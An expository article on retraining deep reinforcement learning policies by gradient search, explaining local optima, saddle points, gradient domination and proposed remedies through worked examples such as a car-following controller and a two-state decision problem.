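# Retraining deep reinforcement learning policies by stochastic gradient search, and the problem of local optima

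## How a trained policy is retrained by stochastic gradient search

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. The network receives a description of its situation and produces an action, the environment returns a numerical reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the total reward tends to rise. When a trained network behaves badly, its developers usually train it further in the same way, starting from its existing weights and using a corrected reward or the situations that went wrong.

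Both rounds of training use a local search. At each step, the search estimates which small change to the weights would raise the reward fastest and makes that change. It can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. This is the problem of local optima, and it matters for retraining in particular because retraining starts from a behaviour that somebody has already judged faulty.

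### A car that keeps its distance

Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to follow the car in front on a highway. At every time step, the controller receives a *state* of four numbers: its own speed, the difference in speed between the two cars, the bumper-to-bumper gap, and a safe time gap that sets how cautiously it should drive. The *action* is an acceleration between −4 and 2 metres per second squared, where the lower limit corresponds to emergency braking on a dry road. Kinematics then determine the car's next speed and, with the leader's motion, the next state.

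The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here a weighted sum of several terms. One term depends on the time to collision, the seconds left before contact if both cars kept their present speeds. This term is zero when the time to collision is above a chosen threshold, −0.75 at half the threshold, and close to −1 just before contact. Other terms penalise jerky acceleration and speeding, and favour low fuel use and a gap near the desired one. A collision brings a penalty of −50.

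An episode is one drive behind one recorded leader. Its *return* is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of −50 that lies 100 steps ahead counts as about −18.

The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In this section, it is a neural network with weights θ that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Kumar and colleagues used TD3, a related method in which the network outputs a single acceleration and a second network, trained alongside it, estimates how good that acceleration is.) The same weights produce different returns on different drives, so the goal of training is to maximize the expected return, J(θ).

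### The policy gradient

J(θ) assigns a height to every setting of the weights, and the *policy gradient* is the direction in which that height rises fastest. In the form that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use for discounted returns, it is

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes a more probable in s. The *advantage* A(s, a) measures how much better it is to take a in s and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from s onwards. The update pushes the action's probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative, and it pushes harder when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

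E is an average over states and actions. It weights states by how often the current policy visits them, with early visits counting more, and actions by how often the policy takes them. A state that the policy never reaches therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, however badly the policy would behave there. The constant 1/(1 − γ) only restores the scale of the discounted sum.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real driving task, but it is easy to estimate. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that weight changes computed from sampled actions and their rewards lie, on average, along the gradient of expected reward. He called this family of algorithms REINFORCE. The procedure is to run the policy, record what happens, compute the product inside the brackets for each recorded step, average the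 products, and move the weights a short way in the resulting direction.

### One update by hand

A minimal example has one state, one decision and one weight, θ. The car either brakes, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), or holds its speed, with probability 1 − p. Suppose braking earns a reward of 1 and holding speed earns 0. The slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, and the simplest version of REINFORCE uses the reward in place of the advantage.

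The policy starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5. If it draws "brake", the reward is 1 and the estimated gradient is (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to θ = 0.05, and the probability of braking rises to 0.5125. If it draws "hold", the reward is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The two actions are equally likely, so the average move is 0.025, which is the step size times the true slope, p(1 − p) = 0.25.

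At θ = −5, by contrast, the policy brakes about once in 150 tries, and the true slope is 0.0066, about 38 times flatter than at θ = 0. Even with the exact slope, a search with step size 0.1 needs roughly 1,600 updates to return to even odds. The search is slow only because the policy rarely tries braking, the action it would learn from. There is no local optimum on the way. *Report on Learning Rules for Discrete-valued Networks* (2023) notes that, for a unit of this kind, the slope always has the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so the best weight lies infinitely far in the direction that favors the better action.

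*Stochastic* refers to the randomness in this example. A real task has several sources of it. The policy samples its actions. The environment also varies. Kumar and colleagues, for example, began each episode by picking a leader's trajectory at random from their training set of 938 pairs of cars. Finally, each update uses a finite batch of experience, often split into smaller random portions. A single batch can therefore produce an update in the wrong direction, for instance when late braking happened to go unpunished in the drives it contains.

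A step that is too long does more harm here than in ordinary supervised learning, because the damaged policy also collects the next batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each change. PPO makes several passes over each batch and tracks the ratio between each recorded action's new probability and its old one. Once that ratio leaves the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective for that action. With ε = 0.2, for example, a well-rewarded action that began at probability 0.5 adds nothing more to the objective once its probability passes 0.6. The policy can still move past this limit because of updates from other samples in the batch, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*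 (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a proper limit on movement. Clipping still worked well on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit on the change. At the start of each update, the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one, so clipping alone does not move the search away from a point where the exact gradient is zero.

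### How retraining differs from training afresh

*Retraining* means further gradient training of an already trained policy, the *starting policy*, on a changed reward, a changed environment or a set of failures. It begins from the starting policy's weights and can use the same update rule as the original training.

A fresh network at first behaves more or less arbitrarily. Kumar and colleagues report low rewards for the first 600 of their 2,000 training episodes, and a rapid rise only around episode 700. A starting policy has already been through that phase, and its weights encode a way of driving, with both good and bad habits. The choice of starting weights can matter even when retraining can change all of them. In experiments on simulated robots, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared saved versions of a pre-trained policy and found that a well-chosen one can give later reinforcement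 learning a better start, including under a method that updates the whole action-generating network.

The pre-trained policy also gathers new data, because most methods for fine-tuning a policy with reinforcement learning begin by running it and learning from what it encounters. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) points this out and therefore treats it as a precondition that the policy at least sometimes takes the useful actions. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, by Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), the starting policy for the dungeon game NetHack had learned by imitating an expert program but rarely got past the first level, so fine-tuning began with hardly any experience of the deeper ones. Some methods increase the old behaviour's influence by penalising actions outside the collected data. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online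 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that this penalty implicitly anchors learning near the region the starting policy visited, because the data come from a sequence of policies that begins with that one.

The objective has also changed. Suppose an engineer decides that the car-following controller takes too many risks and raises the collision penalty from −50 to −3000, a figure that *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives as a typical choice for its own driving reward. The policy's weights are the same as before, but even if the gradient at those weights was zero under the old reward, it will generally not be zero under the new one.

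The search may not detect that slope. If the starting policy crashes in one episode out of 10,000, a batch of 100 episodes contains a crash about one time in a hundred. In the other batches the larger penalty is never applied, so the estimated gradient is the same as it would have been with a penalty of −50. One response is to choose where the episodes begin. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) proposes restarting training from the areas where the agent earlier violated a desired behaviour.

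### Where the search can stop

Wołczyk and colleagues also constructed an example in which a single weight, θ, controls how an agent moves between two states. In the first state, the agent crosses to the second with probability θ and receives a reward of 1; otherwise it stays and receives nothing. In the second, it stays with probability 2|θ − 0.5| and receives a reward of 1; otherwise it returns to the first and receives a reward of −1. The discount factor is 0.9.

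The expected return from the first state depends on θ, which ranges from 0 to 1. At θ = 0 the agent never crosses, and the return is 0. The return rises to a local maximum of 2.22 at θ = 0.11, falls to about 0.34 at θ = 0.5, and then rises to 10 at θ = 1. A policy trained only in the second state could well have θ = 0, because the agent then always stays in that state. Retraining this policy from the first state raises θ to 0.11, where it stops. Retraining from any θ above 0.5 would have led to a return of 10.

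A *stationary point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so that gradient search has no direction to go in. The top of the small hill is one. It is also a *local optimum*: no small change improves on it, though better weights may exist far away. The *global optimum* is the best setting in the whole space that the search may use, here θ = 1. (The slope is not zero at that end of the graph. The search halts because a probability cannot exceed 1.)

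The gradient can be zero at points that are not maxima. With two weights the curve becomes a surface, which can have a *saddle point*. Like a mountain pass, a saddle point is level but rises in one direction and falls in another. With one weight, the nearest equivalent is a level terrace partway up a slope. Some regions are flat, so moving in any direction changes nothing, and others are nearly flat, such as the far end of the braking example. An uphill search can usually leave a saddle point if a disturbance pushes it in the right direction, and sampling noise provides disturbances, but the search may stay near the saddle point for a long time.

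Much of the literature minimises a loss equal to −J(θ), which is equivalent to maximising J(θ). Gradient ascent then becomes gradient descent, and maxima become minima. Some papers therefore refer to a bad local minimum of the loss, which is the same as a bad local optimum of the return.

### Three positions on where retraining ends

One view is that retraining ends at a local optimum determined by its starting point. This is consistent with an early result in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999), which showed that a form of policy-gradient training converges to a locally optimal policy. A second view, for which Agarwal and colleagues supply much of the theory, is that sufficiently rich policies have no bad local optima, so a search that has truly levelled out is close to the best return, provided its training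 covers the states that matter. A third view is that retraining often stalls for reasons that have little to do with local optima, including forgotten skills, missing data and a loss of the network's ability to learn.

The choice between them matters in practice when a policy controls something dangerous. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) uses gradient-based optimisation, again a local search, to repair trained agents that may violate vital safety constraints. Suppose a retrained car still crashes in some rare traffic pattern and its return has stopped rising. If the weights are at a local optimum, more training of the same kind won't stop the crashes, and the engineers need a different starting point or a different search. If rich policies have no such traps, longer training and better coverage of the dangerous states should be enough.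 If the network has lost the ability to learn, extra data may do little, and it needs a separate remedy.

The engineers cannot determine which case they are in from the return curve alone. With a penalty of −50, one crash in 10,000 episodes lowers the average return by 0.005, which would be too small to distinguish from the noise in almost any training run.

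## The case that retraining ends at a local optimum set by its starting point

A general convergence theorem for gradient search covers any *smooth* objective. An objective J(θ) is smooth if there is a constant L such that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L·d. A smooth objective can have any number of local maxima, saddle points and plateaus.

### What the general theorem guarantees

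Suppose each update moves the weights by α times a gradient estimate that is right on average and whose squared length averages at most σ². Smoothness then implies that one update raises the expected return, on average, by at least

α‖∇J(θ)‖² − ½Lα²σ²

Here ‖∇J(θ)‖ is the length of the true gradient. The first term is the gain from moving uphill, and the second is the most that curvature and noise can take away. Over T updates, the return cannot rise by more than Δ, the gap between the starting policy's return and the best possible one. Adding up the T gains and dividing by αT therefore gives

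average of ‖∇J(θ)‖² ≤ Δ/(αT) + ½Lασ²

With a step size proportional to 1/√T, both terms on the right fall as 1/√T, so a long enough search passes at some point through weights where the gradient is small.

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, prove a version of this for policy gradients with discounted rewards. They assume rewards are bounded and the policy's action probabilities vary smoothly with its weights. Convergence is slow, since halving the gradient's length takes 16 times as many steps. Their value for L contains a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³, which is one million at γ = 0.99.

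The theorem bounds the gradient but not the return. In the braking example, the squared slope at θ = −5 is about 0.00004, yet the policy's return is less than 0.01 out of a possible 1. The gradient is also small near a saddle point, so the theorem also holds for a search that stays near one.

### From a small gradient to a local optimum

The basic theorem therefore does not prove that the search converges to a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues complain that parts of the literature claim such convergence from any starting point, when the theory justifies it only for a search that starts near the optimum. People often quote the early theorem by Sutton and colleagues as proof of convergence to a local optimum, but it too establishes only that the gradient tends to zero.

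To get closer to a true local optimum, Zhang and colleagues change the algorithm so that it periodically takes a longer step. Near a saddle point, the longer step amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate, which knocks the weights off the pass, and ordinary steps then carry them uphill. This works only if the noise has some component in the uphill direction. Their proof secures that with three assumptions:

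- All rewards have the same sign and stay a fixed distance away from zero.
- The policy is smooth to second order, so that the curvature of its log-probabilities does not change abruptly either.
- The Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the action probabilities, is positive definite. In other words, no direction leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

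The assumption about rewards is easy to satisfy in a task that never ends, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But when a collision ends the drive, the constant can change the best policy. If every reward is negative, crashing early can increase the total reward. Zhang and colleagues regard the Fisher condition as standard, but many neural networks violate it. In a network of rectified linear units, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes no action probability.

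Under these assumptions, the modified search finds, with high probability, weights where the gradient's norm is at most ε and the upward curvature in any direction is at most proportional to √ε. The bound on the number of steps grows like ε⁻⁹, ignoring a logarithmic factor, compared with ε⁻⁴ for a small gradient alone. Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by about a billion instead of ten thousand. Even then, the result is a local optimum only if every saddle point is *strict*, meaning that at least one direction curves upwards, which rules out level terraces.

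Across 30 runs on a simulated pendulum, the modified search reached a higher return than the ordinary one. Its returns became lower and more variable when the researchers shifted the rewards so that some were positive and some negative. They suggest that those runs stopped at saddle points or other stationary points of varying quality. That is plausible, but they plotted returns and gradient lengths and did not examine the curvature where the runs ended.

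Zhang and colleagues remark that local optima usually perform reasonably well, sometimes about as well as the global optimum. But Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, found almost no guarantees in the literature about the quality of the points where policy gradient methods stop, and they constructed a very small problem with a poor local optimum.

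### One policy, two destinations

DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, give a numerical example of that problem. An agent is in a left state or a right state, and at each step it chooses its next state. Changing state costs 2, staying left costs 1 and staying right costs nothing. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6. The policy must go right with the same probability θ in both states, so it belongs to a *restricted policy class*, a set of policies that cannot choose freely in every state. A driving policy is restricted in this way when two situations that call for different actions give it the same inputs, such as a dry road and an icy one when its only inputs are speeds and gaps.

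The objective here is a cost, so lower is better, and the best policy is θ = 1. The expected cost for any θ takes a few lines to derive:

- In the left state, a step costs (1 − θ)·1 + θ·2 = 1 + θ on average. In the right state, it costs 2(1 − θ).
- The first step therefore costs 0.6(1 + θ) + 0.4·2(1 − θ) = 1.4 − 0.2θ.
- At every later step, the agent is on the right with probability θ, because that is how often it chose to go there. Such a step costs (1 − θ)(1 + θ) + θ·2(1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ − 3θ².
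- The discounts on the later steps add up to 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4.

The total is

C(θ) = 1.4 − 0.2θ + 4(1 + 2θ − 3θ²) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ²

The slope, 7.8 − 24θ, is zero at θ = 0.325, where the cost peaks at 6.67. Below that point, the cost falls as θ decreases. Exact gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes a policy from θ = 0.2 to θ = 0 in five updates, and the policy stays there at a cost of 5.4. From θ = 0.4, the same procedure reaches θ = 1 in eleven updates, at a cost of 1.2. The first policy starts with a slightly lower cost than the second, 6.48 compared with 6.60, but ends with a cost more than four times as high.

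The example also shows how retraining can do worse than training afresh. Suppose the agent first learned θ = 0 on a mirror-image task, in which staying left cost 0 and staying right cost 1. If the costs are then swapped, retraining starts at the local optimum and changes nothing, whereas a fresh policy with θ = 0.5 would reach the best behaviour. Sampling noise can push a policy past the threshold of 0.325 if it starts close to it, but noise helps little near θ = 0 if a weight controls θ through the same S-shaped curve as in the braking example.

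### Why the gradient misses the better policy

Under the policy that always goes left, an agent starting in the left state incurs a cost of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 5. Starting in the right state, it incurs a cost of 2 to move left and 1 at every step after that, for a discounted total of 2 + 0.8·5 = 6. The policy gradient depends on how these totals change if the agent goes right once and then always goes left. Going right once from the left state raises the total by 1.8, to 2 + 0.8·6 = 6.8, while doing so from the right state lowers it by 1.2, to 0.8·6 = 4.8.

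If the policy could choose separately in each state, it would first learn to stay on the right. The right state would then cost nothing, so moving there from the left would cost 2 in total instead of 5, and the policy would learn that as well. With a shared θ, it cannot change what it does on the right without also changing what it does on the left. A policy that always goes left spends 4.6 discounted steps in the left state and 0.4 in the right one, so the loss on the left outweighs the gain on the right by 4.6·1.8 − 0.4·1.2 = 7.8, which is the slope of C at θ = 0. In Bhandari and Russo's terms, the class contains the optimal policy but is not *closed under policy improvement*, since improving a policy in the class state by state can produce one outside it.

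DeWeese and Qu trace the failure to the fact that the gradient reflects only the effect of changing one action at a time. The better plan from the left state is to incur a cost of 2 once and then stay on the right for a while. If the agent goes right for k steps before reverting to its habit, the total cost is 2 + 6·0.8^k, which is 6.8, 5.84, 5.07 and 4.46 for k from 1 to 4. Only the last is below 5. But the agent draws each action independently, so when θ rises from 0 to, say, 0.001, it goes right once in a thousand steps and four times in a row about once in a trillion attempts. The gradient at θ = 0 includes only effects proportional to θ. Plans that require two or more changed actions contribute in proportion to θ² or higher powers, so they don't affect the gradient, no matter how good they are.

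This limitation does not depend on having too little data. Even the exact gradient at θ = 0 points the wrong way.

### Testing a change for several steps

DeWeese and Qu propose to fix this by making the agent stick to its choices during training. Their *k-step policy gradient* treats a random policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies, here "always left" and "always right". The agent draws one of them, follows it for k steps, and then draws again. With k = 1, this is the ordinary policy. With k = 2, θ = 0 is still a local optimum. With k = 3, the expected cost becomes about 5.4 − 1.05θ − 3.15θ², which falls steadily from θ = 0 to θ = 1, so θ = 0 is no longer a local optimum.

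Their general guarantee concerns any point where this modified search can stop. On average, a deterministic policy drawn from the final lottery costs at most

8γ^k · g_max/(1 − γ)

more than the best deterministic policy in the class, where g_max is the largest possible cost of a step. With exact gradients, the additional error after T updates shrinks like 1/T. For a smooth objective in general, exact gradients guarantee only that the length of the gradient shrinks like 1/√T, which leaves the cost itself open. The improvement comes from an approximate form of *gradient domination*, the property that a small gradient implies a near-optimal result.

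The bound is loose. Costs can differ by at most 2g_max/(1 − γ) between any two policies, so the bound equals 4γ^k times that range. In the two-state example, it rules out the trap only once k reaches 14, although the trap has disappeared by k = 3. With γ = 0.99, it rules out nothing until k reaches about 138, and it guarantees a result within 1% of the range only once k reaches about 600.

Computation limits the method in two ways. Evaluating a candidate for k steps takes longer as k grows, particularly in a random environment, where the search has to average over many simulated runs. More seriously, the simplest version keeps one weight for every deterministic policy, and there are already about a million of these with two actions and 20 distinguishable observations. In one of DeWeese and Qu's examples, two agents on a short track have only nine joint positions but 576 joint deterministic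 policies, and the trap persists until k = 7. DeWeese and Qu suggest that a generative neural network could represent the lottery in larger problems, but all their experiments use similarly small problems.

A policy can also get stuck at a local optimum when it may choose freely in every state but doesn't visit the states that matter. DeWeese and Qu describe an agent that starts in the middle of a row of seven cells. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 1 per step and the rightmost gives 20, but two cells on the way to the right each give a penalty of 3. The total discounted reward is 7.29 for always going left and 140.67 for always going right. Yet changing any single action doesn't improve on always going left, because the agent would step into a penalty cell and then turn back.

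Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025) address this kind of trap in *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*. At each state the policy visits, their search estimates an action's value by looking ahead m further steps, choosing the best action at each, and assuming the old policy only after that. With m = 0, this is the ordinary policy gradient. Their example is a ladder of five states, where the only reward is for going right at the top and the starting policy always goes left from the bottom. The ordinary gradient there is zero, and the search stays stuck at depths up to 3 but finds the optimal policy at depth 4, the distance to the top. According to Koren and colleagues, PPO cannot escape from this starting point either, and escaping through occasional random actions may take time that grows exponentially with the number of states.

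They prove that every stationary point at depth m is also a stationary point at depth m − 1. Increasing the depth can therefore remove stationary points but never add any, so the worst one never gets worse. With unlimited depth, only optimal policies remain. They leave open whether some finite depth is always enough and how fast the search converges. Their theorem assumes a policy that can choose freely in each state, so it doesn't cover the two-state example with its shared θ.

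Looking ahead requires a model of the environment. With a complete table of transitions and rewards, the extra computation grows in proportion to the lookahead depth, m. Without such a table, a plain search tree with four actions has more than a million branches at depth 10. Koren and colleagues tested lookahead on small tabular problems and left a version for deep networks to future work. In a well-connected random environment with ten states, the ordinary gradient did almost as well as lookahead.

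Lookahead can lower the return, which ordinary policy gradient with exact gradients never does. In a problem called Tightrope, the agent immediately starts heading for a reward beyond a risky state, before it has learned the correct action in that state. For a few iterations it incurs a penalty of −10 more often than before, and then its return recovers and reaches the optimum. A temporary drop like this is tolerable in a simulator, but it would make lookahead a poor way to retrain a physical system such as a car on the road.

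### Two agents that have to agree

The two-state trap depends on a policy that cannot see its own state. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, show that a trap can arise when nothing is hidden. Two cooperating agents each choose action a or action b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The first agent chooses a with probability p and the second with probability q, independently of each other, so their expected reward is

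J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

The slope with respect to p is 3q − 1, and with respect to q it is 3p − 1. When both probabilities are below 1/3, both slopes are negative, and gradient search moves the agents to p = q = 0, where they earn 1 instead of 2. Neither agent can do better alone, because an agent that switches to a while the other still plays b earns nothing. With small, exact steps, the search reaches this worse outcome from starting points where p + q < 2/3, which are about 22% of all starting points.

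If a single controller chose both actions together, it would assign a probability to each of the four combinations. The expected reward would be twice the probability of (a, a) plus the probability of (b, b). This function is linear, so it has no local optimum apart from the best one. The worse local optimum arises because the two actions are chosen independently. It could also arise in a single controller that draws its steering and braking independently.

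When an agent can't fully observe its state, the gradient can also be zero at a bad policy that isn't a local maximum. In another example by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, an agent controls a system with three states but can't tell which one it is in. It goes left with probability p and earns 1 per step in two of the states. At p = 1/2 the gradient is zero by symmetry, and the agent averages 0.67 per step, while p = 1/4 would give 0.77. The formula for the reward shows that p = 1/2 is the worst choice. Noise would soon move a search away from such a point, but a report that the gradient had reached zero would not show whether the policy was good.

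Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness, the *entropy* of each agent's choices. A strong enough bonus makes the objective concave, like a single dome, so gradient search finds its top from any start, but this is the top of the altered objective. In the two-agent game, the objective becomes concave at a bonus weight of 0.75, where the best policy has each agent choosing *a* about 91% of the time. The agents then mismatch about one time in six and earn 1.66 instead of 2. A weight of about 0.33 would already remove the inferior local optimum in this game with almost no loss of reward, but the theorem covers only bonuses strong enough to make the objective concave. One could also remove the bonus afterwards and continue the search, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that this works in general.

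### Why no cheap method removes every trap

Each remedy so far requires a long lookahead, a model of the environment, an enormous number of weights or a different objective. Complexity theory suggests that some such requirement is unavoidable. Vlassis, Littman and Barber showed in 2012 that finding the best memoryless controller under partial observation is *NP-hard*. If a method could always find that controller in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, thousands of other problems could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

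A simple example shows why finding the best policy can be hard. Take a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In each episode, the environment picks one condition at random and shows the agent its three letters one at a time. The agent answers "true" or "false" to each letter and earns 1 if its answers satisfy the condition. It sees only the current letter and has no memory, so it must treat A the same way in every condition that contains it. Finding the best policy therefore means finding the truth values that satisfy the most conditions, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Random answers don't help, because if the policy for every other letter is fixed, the expected reward is linear in the probability of answering "true" to A. One of the two definite answers is therefore always at least as good as a mixture.

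A gradient search on this problem can stop at any assignment that can't be improved by changing one answer, even if changing several together would improve it, as in the two-state example. The k-step gradient does not contradict the hardness result, because its guarantee would require a probability distribution over all 2ⁿ ways of answering n letters.

The problem is harder still when policies have memory or there are several agents. DeWeese and Qu note that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete in general, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. Planning for a team whose members have separate observations is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time method exists. For policy gradients more broadly, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues describe finding the global optimum as NP-hard outside a few special settings.

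These results concern the worst cases of each kind of problem, so they don't show how often a real controller reaches a trap or how much return it loses there. The letter game is hard only because the agent can't see the whole condition. If it could see the condition along with each letter, it could answer "true" to A in one condition and "false" in another, and so satisfy every condition on the list.

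## The case that rich policies have no bad local optima

The traps in the two-state problem and the letter game arise because the policy must treat different situations alike. If a policy can instead set its action probabilities separately in every state, and training covers the states that matter, then the expected return is the best possible wherever its exact gradient is zero. Retraining would reach the same return from any starting policy, and the starting policy would affect only how long it takes.

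This needs a proof because the return is still not concave in the action probabilities, as Agarwal and colleagues show with a small example. The proof relies on gradient domination, and the two-state problem shows how it works.

### The two-state problem with separate choices

In that problem, switching costs 2, staying left costs 1 and staying right costs 0, and a policy with one shared probability of going right could get stuck at "always left". A richer policy has a separate probability of going right for each state, θ_L from the left state and θ_R from the right state.

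As before, going right once under "always left" lowers the right state's total cost from 6 to 4.8 but raises the left state's from 5 to 6.8. Gradient descent therefore raises θ_R, while θ_L stays at 0 for the moment.

As θ_R rises, the total cost of the right state falls. While θ_L = 0, this cost is 6(1 − θ_R)/(1 − 0.8θ_R), which equals 3.75 at θ_R = 0.75. Going right from the left state then costs 2 + 0.8·3.75 = 5, the same as staying. Once θ_R passes 0.75, going right costs less than staying, and θ_L starts to rise too. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.01, the search takes about 80 updates to reach θ_R = 0.75 and about 200 to reach the best policy, which always goes right and has an average cost of 1.2.

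### The gradient domination inequality

Agarwal and colleagues prove a general bound on how much return a policy can be missing when its gradient is small:

J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) ≤ max over s of [d*(s)/d(s)] · max over π′ of (π′ − π)·∇J_μ(π)

The left side is the shortfall in return of the current policy π relative to an optimal policy π*. The gradient is taken with respect to the action probabilities themselves. Training episodes start from states drawn from a distribution μ, and the policy is evaluated from starting states drawn from ρ.

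The expression (π′ − π)·∇J_μ(π) is the slope of the return in the direction of another policy π′. Its maximum over π′ is zero exactly when no small change in the action probabilities increases the return to first order, so this maximum measures how far the search is from a stationary point.

The ratio d*(s)/d(s) measures the *mismatch* between the states an optimal policy visits and those the search visits. d*(s) is the discounted share of time an optimal policy spends in state s when it starts from ρ, and d(s) is the share the current policy spends there during training. The inequality uses the largest ratio over all states. If an optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the current policy spends 0.1%, the largest ratio is at least 100, so the same small slope could occur with a shortfall 100 times larger than if the two policies visited every state equally often.

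The two-state problem shows where the ratio comes from. "Always left" has an average cost of 5.4, which is 4.2 more than the best policy. An optimal policy spends 0.6 discounted steps on the left and 4.4 on the right. Relative to "always left", going right once raises the cost by 1.8 on the left and lowers it by 1.2 on the right. Weighting these changes by the optimal policy's visits gives 4.4·1.2 − 0.6·1.8 = 4.2, the difference in cost between the two policies. This identity, the *performance difference lemma*, holds for any two policies.

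The gradient contains the same loss and saving, but it weights them by the current policy's visits. "Always left" spends only 0.4 discounted steps on the right, so the slope there is 0.4·1.2 = 0.48. The mismatch is 4.4/0.4 = 11, and the inequality gives a bound of 11·0.48 = 5.28. This exceeds the true value of 4.2 because the bound leaves out the loss on the left.

From the inequality, Agarwal and colleagues derive a limit on the training time for exact gradients. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the search finds a policy within ε of the best after about

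64γ·S·A·D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

updates, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest ratio of d*(s) to μ(s). The limit is very loose. With the two-state costs rescaled to fit and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 1.5 billion updates, whereas the search needs roughly 2,000 at the step size that the theorem prescribes. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶ alone is a trillion. The theorem therefore establishes where the search ends but is of little use for predicting when.

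### What happens when every episode starts on the left

The mismatch is finite only if training reaches every state that an optimal policy uses. Suppose every episode in the two-state problem starts on the left. Under "always left", the agent never visits the right state, so the possible reduction in cost there, from 6 to 4.8, has zero weight in the gradient. The gradient then depends only on the left state, where going right once has a cost of 6.8 and staying has a cost of 5. The policy therefore remains at "always left", with a cost of 5, although the best policy from the left has a cost of 2.

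So the trap returns even though the policy observes its state and can choose any action there. The inequality still holds, but the mismatch is now 4/0, which is infinite, so the bound no longer rules out bad local optima.

A little random exploration does not help much. At θ_L = 0.01 and θ_R = 0, the agent occasionally crosses, so the slope for raising θ_R is no longer zero, but it is only about 0.05. The slope for lowering θ_L is about 8.9, so a single update with step size 0.01 brings θ_L back to 0, and the agent stops visiting the right state.

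The trap disappears if any episodes start on the right. If a fraction q of episodes starts there, the initial slope for θ_R is 1.2q. Crossing from the left becomes worthwhile after about 32/q updates, which is 80 at the original q = 0.4 and 32,000 at q = 0.001. The mismatch grows by almost the same factor, from 11 to about 4,000.

This is why the inequality distinguishes μ from ρ. A controller that will always start on the left when deployed can still train from both sides. If the policy class is unrestricted, one policy is optimal from every starting state, and it remains optimal when the starting states change. This argument fails for a restricted class, where the best compromise can depend on how often each situation occurs in training.

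Agarwal and colleagues also prove that some condition of this kind is necessary when a method's progress is measured by the size of the gradient. In a long chain of states where the agent must pick the right one of four actions at every step, a policy can try every action and still have an exponentially small gradient far from the optimum. The mismatch in this example grows at least in proportion to 4 to the power of the chain's length.

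In theory, a variant called *natural policy gradient* avoids the mismatch by rescaling each update so that rarely visited states count as much as common ones. In every state, it multiplies an action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's advantage. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact advantages, it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, or 500 in the two-state setting above, regardless of where episodes start. But the method needs the advantages even in states that the policy rarely reaches. An agent that learns from samples has to visit those states to estimate them, so it needs more data when coverage is poor.

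### From action probabilities to softmax weights

A network usually computes a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The simplest softmax policy has one adjustable score per state and action, so it can still choose freely in every state.

The conversion weakens the link between slope and shortfall because the slope with respect to an action's score is also multiplied by that action's probability. This is why the gradient in the braking example was so small when the policy almost never braked. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that exact gradient ascent converges to the optimal return if training episodes start in every state with positive probability and the step size is small enough. They leave open whether it would still converge if episodes never started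 in some states.

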